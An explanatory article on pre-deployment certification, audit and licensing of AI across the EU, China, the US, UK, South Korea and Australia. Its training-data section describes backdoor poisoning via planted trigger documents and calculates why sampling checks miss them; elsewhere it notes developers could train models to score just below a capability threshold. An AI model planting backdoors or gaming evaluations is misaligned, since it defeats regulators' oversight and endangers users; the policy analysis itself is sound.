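# Government certification and auditing of AI systems before deployment

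## What certification, audit and licensing mean for AI

Government certification and auditing of AI systems before deployment means that a state, or a body working under its rules, examines an AI system before the public can use it. Cars, medicines and electrical goods already go through similar procedures. Evidence about the product is collected and compared with a set of requirements, and the result affects whether the maker may sell it.

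Governments came late to the idea of certifying AI, and they disagree about it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly advocated licences for the most powerful models in 2023. Few governments took up the suggestion. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The next day the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both statements. How far Metreweli's comparison holds depends on what approval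 means for aircraft and drugs, and on what sort of product an AI model is.

### The five steps

A full review has five steps. Lawmakers or an agency first bring a system into scope based on, for example, its intended use (such as screening job applicants) or the amount of computation used to train it. The developer or an outside tester then gathers evidence, such as test results and records of the training data. Someone judges that evidence against a standard. If the judgement has legal force, it leads to release, release on conditions, or refusal; otherwise, no decision follows. Finally, the authority can revise the decision when the system changes or turns out to cause harm.

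NIST, the US government's standards institute, teaches a similar sequence for products in general, with a question for each stage. The requirement stage covers "How should it perform?", determination covers "How do we know it performs?", attestation covers who vouches for the result, and surveillance covers "What about assurances next week?" NIST has no separate stage for scope or for the decision to allow release. Its subject is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets requirements, which ends in a statement about the product. Other laws govern what a government does with that statement.

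A country can have some of the steps without the others, as Britain does. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). By most accounts, it gathers evidence well. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps around that work, including no definition of acceptable risk and no statutory power to obtain access to a model or halt its deployment. AISI, which is not a regulator, tests what developers agree to show it. It has no legal standard for judging the results, and nobody is obliged to act on a bad one.

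### Who judges, and what the judgement does

News reports use certification, audit, licensing and registration almost interchangeably. The terms differ in who judges the system, what standard it is judged against, and whether releasing it without a favourable result is unlawful.

Standards bodies have settled terms for who carries out an assessment. According to NIST, the first party is the supplier, the second is the buyer or user, and the third is an independent body. Independence here means having no stake in the sale, though NIST's training slides note that third parties "do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment" because they earn their living from it.

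Self-declaration is the supplier's own statement that its product meets published requirements. By putting the CE mark on a phone charger sold in Europe, for example, the manufacturer declares that the charger satisfies every EU law that applies. For many products, nobody outside the company has checked this. Where the risk is higher, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to do this work, and its number appears beside the mark. In both cases, selling a covered product without the mark is illegal. A review can therefore be compulsory without being independent, including under AI rules that a government describes as mandatory.

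Certification leaves the judgement to an outside party. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, whose wording Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, reserves "declaration" for the first party's statement and "certification" for a third party's. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* makes the same distinction in a table, where a manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods but the entry for certifying them is "N/A". The table also includes accreditation, in which another body vouches for the competence of certifiers and laboratories.

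In vehicle type approval, an authority confirms that production samples of a design meet set performance standards, and the manufacturer can then build the design in quantity. Once one EU country has approved a type of car, the others accept it. A carmaker cannot lawfully sell without the approval, but that requirement comes from vehicle law, not the certificate. Many certificates are voluntary, and according to the ISO standard, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

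An audit is an examination that need not end in a verdict. NIST groups it with testing and inspection under "determination", the stage for gathering evidence. In a financial audit, for example, outside accountants check a company's books against accounting standards and publish an opinion, while the company continues to operate. US states have debated whether to require similar audits of AI developers. According to CSIS, Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, while the laws passed in California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Earlier versions of both laws required outside evaluation, but drafters removed the requirement. A law can require an audit without making developers wait for the auditor's approval before release.

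Licensing bars the release of a product until a regulator approves it. A drug company, for example, runs clinical trials and submits the results, and a regulator weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a stated disease. Selling the drug before approval is illegal. When NIST first issued guidance on conformity assessment to federal agencies, in 2000, it treated licensing as a separate activity. Its original definition of conformity assessment, which LegalFix's *Section 287.2* reproduces and which NIST revised in 2020, excluded any mandatory procedure for "granting permission" to produce, market or use a good. A certifier checks whether a product meets a list of requirements, while a licensing authority may be able to refuse a product that meets all of them.

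Registration is the least demanding requirement. The maker puts certain facts on an official record, and the authority checks little beyond whether the entry is complete. For example, a cosmetics company must submit details of a new face cream through an EU portal before selling it, but it does not have to wait for approval. China's filing system for generative AI services is registration in name but operates much more like a licence.

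### Models, systems and ordinary products

All of these procedures depend on agreement about what the product is, and with AI it could be at least two things, a model or a system. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is what people use: a model combined with an interface, standing instructions, filters, and often tools such as a web browser or permission to run code. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction, treating a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts.

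The same model can sit inside a homework tutor, a hospital's records software and an agent that edits a bank's code. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), an international report for the World Internet Conference, argues that recent gains in capability come increasingly from the combination of model, tools and environment, and that risk arises from tool use and organisational processes as well as from what a model writes. If this is right, a test of the bare model can miss dangers that appear once it has a browser and a password. But testing one finished system gives little evidence about the next system built on the same model.

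The choice also determines who has to answer questions about the system. The company that builds a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, but it may never see the training records of the model inside. The model's developer has those records but cannot foresee most of the model's uses. Car regulators face a milder version of this problem with engines and other components, because an engine maker knows the basic function its product will serve.

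Regulators usually approve a product for a purpose, such as a drug for treating a disease or a brake for stopping a car, and that purpose determines what they measure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, differs from conventional tools because it "can serve many purposes". Lawmakers have responded either by regulating particular uses, as the EU does for high-risk systems, or by choosing a few severe harms and asking whether a model could contribute to them. The lists of harms differ, so two competent examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. All the American state bills that CSIS compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. The EU's list adds large-scale manipulation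 and violations of rights.

Engineers specify a brake's design, so an inspector can compare the finished part with the drawing, and physics gives some confidence about how it will perform at untested speeds. No engineer writes out an AI model's behaviour in this way. It emerges from training, and the developer learns what the model does largely by trying it, so even a thousand acceptable answers do not guarantee that the next one will be acceptable.

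Metreweli's pharmaceutical comparison fits AI better than the aviation one. Chemists cannot predict all of a drug's side effects from its molecular structure either, which is why regulators require trials. But patients in a trial roughly resemble those who will later take the drug, and patients do not try to make it fail, whereas some users of an AI model deliberately search for inputs that the testers missed.

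Unlike a pill, an AI system can also change after it is approved. Developers retrain models, rewrite their instructions, connect them to new tools and tighten or loosen their filters, and business customers adapt them further. A certificate therefore applies to one version, and the version on sale six months later may be different. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The committee calls them easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. An authority can order the developer to stop distributing such a model, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so the last of the five steps loses most of its effect.

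None of this is entirely unique to AI. Carmakers send software updates to vehicles that regulators approved years earlier, and doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that no regulator considered. But such cases are marginal in the older regimes and normal for general-purpose AI. Regulators can therefore rely less on a single decision before release, and must rely more on skilled testing and the ability to act afterwards. Governments are weak in both areas. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

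### Where six jurisdictions stand

The table below gives the position in early December 2026. Its "mandatory" category includes reviews that developers carry out on themselves, which affects South Korea most. Under the Korean AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies must work out whether their own systems fall under the stricter rules and manage the risks if they do, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains to American exporters. Providers of high-impact AI, meaning AI for uses such as hiring or loan decisions, are asked only to "endeavour" to obtain outside certification in advance, according to *Korea's new AI law not Brussels' progeny*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE.

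Britain's voluntary approach may not last. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause, tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. The clause is compatible with Reynolds's refusal in December, because it would allow testing without requiring every model to pass a test. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that AI companies would face mandatory safeguards under a new regulator, including independent checks of frontier models.

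| Jurisdiction | Review before release | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mandatory for high-risk systems, on a phased timetable | Makers assess most systems themselves |
| China | Mandatory for public generative AI services that could sway opinion | The authorities must accept a filing first |
| United States | Voluntary at federal level | Developers may give the government early access under Executive Order 14409 |
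| United Kingdom | Voluntary | AISI tests models by agreement with developers |
| South Korea | Mandatory self-assessment, voluntary certification | The government is generally deferring fines for at least a year |
| Australia | Proposed | Independent checks of frontier models |

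## Which systems have to be reviewed

Lawmakers set the scope of review, the first of the five steps, using four kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, what a system is for, and the type of service together with how many people it reaches. Each trigger depends on different information, which an authority can obtain at a different time, and each fails in a different way.

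### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This puts the model in the class with "systemic risk", the Act's label for models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act use a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

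A common approximation gives the figure for a planned model:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. The 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is

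6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the European threshold but below the American and Korean ones. If it were trained on 4 trillion tokens, it would fall just below the European threshold too. It would need about 42 trillion to cross the American and Korean thresholds.

The authority needs only a few numbers, but nearly all of them come from the developer. The developer has them early because a large training run takes "considerable planning", according to recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A provider whose model is large but unremarkable, perhaps because the training data was poor, can argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk, though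 the Commission may reject the argument.

Models that wrongly fall outside the presumption are the bigger problem. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would take only 9 × 10^24 in two years and would fall outside the presumption. Some models are also designed to use only part of their parameters for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model that used a tenth of them would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text.

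The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Raising the figure would keep the group small as developers use more compute for training. But if the concern is a fixed level of danger, the figure should fall, because models will need less compute to reach that level over time.

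Distillation breaks the link between compute and ability more abruptly, because a small model trained on a large one's answers acquires much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines therefore count the original model's compute when determining whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works well when one company owns both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model through its public interface may not know how much compute the competitor used.

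The training total doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer, even when that computation is heavy. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they do better on hard tasks the longer they reason. When it answers, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10^14 FLOP on a 500-token reply and 8 × 10^17 FLOP on a million tokens of reasoning, two thousand times as much.

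The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that compute "is a screen, not a definition of risk" and that developers can plan their training to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. New York's RAISE Act partly takes this approach. According to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute. A spending test makes it harder for developers to avoid the law by splitting work across several models, but it misses a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

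### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by what they can do. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, designates the models after consulting other officials. Developers of covered models may then give the government early access, but the order does not require them to.

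The framework that officials showed to selected companies in August appears to have narrowed this. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. "State of the art" is also relative, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes the same problem with the word "frontier". A model could stop being covered because a competitor released a better one, while remaining just as useful to a hacker.

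An authority cannot measure capability until there is a working model to test. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, but Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. By then, the developer has already paid for training.

Testing exempts some systems that should be reviewed and includes some that should not. A model will escape review if examiners fail to draw out its full ability, or if its main danger is biological and the benchmark tests only cyber skills. A tool built for defenders may require review because finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

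There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from published test items which attack methods American officials worry about. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold, and the score would then reveal little about the model.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that determines which models are covered. "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The order tells officials to share assessments only "as appropriate" and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, advised developers to assess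 whether their models could fall within scope, which is hard to do when the test isn't public.

Large companies have an advantage here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended the August meeting, but according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Other public evidence about capability may also be getting scarcer. In June, a letter from a Republican senator (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce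 Department's AI testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

There is a strong case for keeping test items and methods secret, but only a weak one for keeping anything else secret. De Mooy, who accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, points to export controls, where for decades the US government published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that made a product subject to control but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish its criteria for which AI systems get reviewed and keep the tests classified. The criteria would probably have to use compute or a public benchmark, so they would have the same weaknesses as those measures, but developers would at least know when to expect a review.

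The EU also has a more open route based on capability. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, training data and compute. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. A provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons.

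### Intended use

For most AI systems in Europe, high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, not on the size or skill of the underlying model. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas Annex III covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

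An authority can apply this test before a system is trained, by reading the provider's description of the product. Small differences in what a system does can change its classification. According to examples from the European Commission, an AI system that sends out invitations to mammograms is high-risk if it also checks who is eligible, because eligibility governs access to healthcare. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care generally is not. Keeping a person in charge does not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026.

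Article 6 exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, because a list of uses will include some trivial software. The exemption can apply when a system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. For example, it could cover software that converts job applications into a common format. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that scores the applicants could not qualify.

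The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before release and show the document to any authority that asks for it. The July 2026 version of the law, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* copies from the official text, keeps both the exception and the duty to document it. Letting providers decide saves regulators from examining thousands of harmless tools, but a company that understates what its product does may escape notice until somebody complains. Customers can also get around the test, for example by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank job candidates when its provider never intended that use.

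None of this binds providers yet, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### Reach and type of service

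China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Any such service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Chinese internet rules from 2018 apply these terms to forums, chat groups, live-streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its views or could move people to act together.

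The authority needs to know how the service works and who its audience is, which becomes clear around the time of launch. A company can run a chatbot for its own staff without a filing but may need one when it opens the same chatbot to customers. The phrase is vague enough for officials to include almost any public chatbot, even a homework helper that is unlikely to be used to organise a protest. A much more capable model that serves only a company's own engineers is exempt, even if it writes malicious code well, so the rule suits a government concerned with public opinion much better than one concerned with cyberattacks.

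Reach plays a smaller role in European law, where one criterion for designating a general-purpose model is its availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

### Exemptions

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release, although Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that it still covers testing in real-world conditions. Without this exemption, scientists would have to comply with product law for every experiment. But developers now use unreleased models in their own work. On one reading of the Act, a company that uses a new model to write its own software has put the model into service and lost the exemption, unless the work is purely scientific research.

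The American order has a similar gap, because its early access period counts back from a planned release to outside partners. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of public ones. It adds that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model. The institute proposes extending the voluntary framework to any model that matches or beats its developer's best, requiring companies to disclose such models, or having them report regularly on the models they have.

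The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The justification is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a police force later adopts a military system, the Act applies and the force must ensure that the system complies. But Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. A system that scans crowds for terrorists could plausibly serve either, and the agency using it has an incentive to choose the label that avoids review.

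Open-weight models cause the sharpest disagreement. The EU exempts them from some paperwork unless they are in the systemic-risk class. The White House left them out of its framework. Nolan reports that some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argue that it could hurt the makers of open models by pushing customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because a review before release matters most when the model cannot be recalled afterwards.

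The practical defence of excluding open-weight models is that a voluntary scheme could not reach the ones that most worry Washington. It "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Including open-weight models would therefore mostly affect American developers, and an attacker could use Chinese models instead. This weakens the case for including them, but an American open-weight model could still be the first to offer a dangerous capability to everyone. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry executives in August they were considering adding open models.

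## Checking the training data

Training data is the earliest evidence available about a system under review. The developer assembles most of it before training begins, when there is no model to test and faults are still easy to fix.

An authority may look for six kinds of problem. Some material, such as images of child abuse, is illegal to possess, but a developer can often use personal data and copyrighted works lawfully, with permission or on another legal ground. Bias usually lies in the collection as a whole. For example, ten years of job applications from a firm that hired mostly men can teach a hiring tool to prefer men. Dangerous technical material, such as a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals, may be legal, published and useful to medicine. An attacker can also plant documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase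 appears.

The authority can require the developer to describe the data, inspect records such as licences and collection logs, or sample the data itself. A description takes little work, but the authority has to trust it. Records show where the data came from but much less about what it contains, so checking the contents requires looking at the data. California relies on descriptions alone, the EU adds a right to see some datasets, and China uses all three methods.

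### China's sampling rules

China's rules come from two documents. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told companies how to carry out the safety assessment they submit when they file a service. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but officials use it when they handle filings, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

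Before collecting any data, the developer takes a random sample from each proposed source, which may be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. The phrase covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. It must then filter everything it has collected to remove any such content, even from sources that passed.

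The developer also needs documentation for each kind of data: a licence for open datasets, a contract and the supplier's commitments about origin and quality for purchased data, and users' authorisation for what they typed. It must keep collection records for material it gathered from the web, and it may not take pages whose owners prohibit automated crawling. A companion standard requires each sample to carry details such as its web address or dataset name, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training*. Foreign data must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

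An appendix sets out how an assessor can check all this. The main checks are:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Records of source screening | 10% of the records | The developer used no source above the 5% limit |
| Data the developer collected itself | 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record |
| Purchased data | 10% of transaction records | Every purchase has a contract, commitments and a record of review |
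| Content, read by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% are free of the listed risks |
| Content, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% are free of the listed risks |
| Personal information | 4,000 items from all the data | Consent or another legal ground exists in every case |

The software check uses classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories) and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer should update weekly. Its pass rate is higher than the one for human readers, possibly because software misses faults that people notice, though neither document gives a reason.

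The "types" in the table are text, images, audio and video. In 2024 the 4,000 items came from the whole collection, so if images made up 1% of it, a reviewer would have seen about 40 of them. The 2025 standard calls for 4,000 images. But it is looser in another way, because it moves the sample sizes and pass rates, which the 2024 document listed among its requirements, to an appendix marked "for reference". Only the 5% limit on sources remains in the main text.

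The developer can do the assessment itself. Under the 2024 rules it could also hire an outside body. An in-house report had to be signed by at least three responsible people, or two if the company's legal representative also held one of the other posts. A report could conclude that the company met the requirements only in part, if it explained why. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because developers in China compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

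The categories also omit some risks that worry other governments. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but none of its 31 risk categories (the 29 above and two about unreliable answers) names them, so a virology paper that alarmed an American official would probably pass the check.

### What 4,000 items can show

Suppose the text data consists of a billion documents, and readers find 160 faulty ones in a random sample of 4,000. The pass rate is exactly 96%, and the 95% margin of error is

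1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true rate therefore probably lies between 95.4% and 96.6%. It makes almost no difference whether the collection holds a billion documents or a hundred million, because precision depends on the size of the sample. If 5% of the documents were faulty, the collection would nearly always fail, and if 3% were faulty it would nearly always pass. For common faults, then, 4,000 items are plenty. A passing collection can still contain 40 million faulty documents, since that is 4% of a billion.

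Rare faults are another matter. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that 250 planted documents could compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 250 such documents lie among a billion, the chance that the sample contains even one is roughly

4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

or 0.1%. For a 95% chance of catching one, the assessor would need to sample about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one full-time reader about a hundred years.

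The software check covers far more documents. It samples a tenth of the collection, or 100 million documents, which would include about 25 of the planted ones. But a planted document need not contain any banned word or topic, so the software might well miss it. Even if it flagged all 25, the result would be the same, because a 98% pass rate allows two million faulty documents in the sample. The Chinese standard deals with tampering separately, by requiring developers to inspect the trained model regularly for backdoors, the hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

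Under the rule on personal information, which seems much stricter, the data fails if a single sampled item contains personal information used without consent or another legal ground. Even if all 4,000 sampled items pass, the assessor can only be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.075% of the documents break the rule, or 750,000 in a billion.

Investigators who know what they are looking for can search the whole collection. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, using digital fingerprints of known abuse images among other methods, and found over a thousand confirmed cases. A random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly have missed them all. But fingerprints can't detect new material, such as documents that an attacker writes and plants in the data.

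### Dataset access and public summaries in Europe

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the datasets behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must document where the data came from and how it was prepared and labelled, look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act has no equivalent of the 96% rule. Whether a dataset is good enough depends on the system's purpose, and counting faulty items can't show that it suits that purpose. A set of medical scans from one Finnish hospital might contain no errors and still be a poor basis for a product meant for patients in Sicily.

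To find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally bars it from using. The original Act made an exception for high-risk systems. The amendments of July 2026 moved this exception to a new Article 4a and broadened it, as ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* explains. The exception now covers providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had proposed relaxing the exception's test from "strict necessity" to ordinary necessity, but the Parliament and the Council refused.

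Article 74 of the Act gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. This is a stronger power than reading a company's own assessment, because officials can choose which data to examine. They will have little to enforce with it before December 2027, when Article 10 starts to apply to providers of systems with listed uses. They may also be unable to get all the training data from a company that builds on someone else's model, because it probably holds only the data it used to adapt that model.

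The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content and to keep more detailed documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone these duties. The summary has been compulsory for new models, including open-weight ones, since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

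The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form. The provider selects a size band for each type of data. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two models in that band could differ by a factor of 10,000 in the amount of text they were trained on. The provider names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. It also lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

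For commercially licensed data, the provider has to state only that it has licences and what types of data they cover, because the rights holders already know about the deals. It must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. It must also state whether it trained on users' conversations, and name any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, which could help reveal distillation. It doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as a trade secret.

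The list will probably include a large newspaper's domain but not a small blog's. If a provider scraped ten million domains, nine million would be missing. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they may refuse. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

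### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires only disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, and the use of synthetic (AI-generated) data. The law applies to free services and to releases as far back as 2022, and it has no exemption for small companies. It contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

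In the last days of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data disclosure law. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

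The strength of xAI's trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the state can demand. California says that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. A summary that general tells a rival almost nothing, which weakens the trade-secret argument, but it is also of little use to an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing. A summary detailed enough to help the illustrator would give xAI a better case. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, nevertheless supports disclosure. In a brief it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026),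 it argues that the public needs more information about systems whose makers control nearly all of it.

### When faults come to light after training

Deleting a document from the dataset does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to filter the data and retrain the model from scratch. Filtering can work well when the developer does it before the first training run. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them this material with up to 300 million tokens of it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. The models could still use such information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

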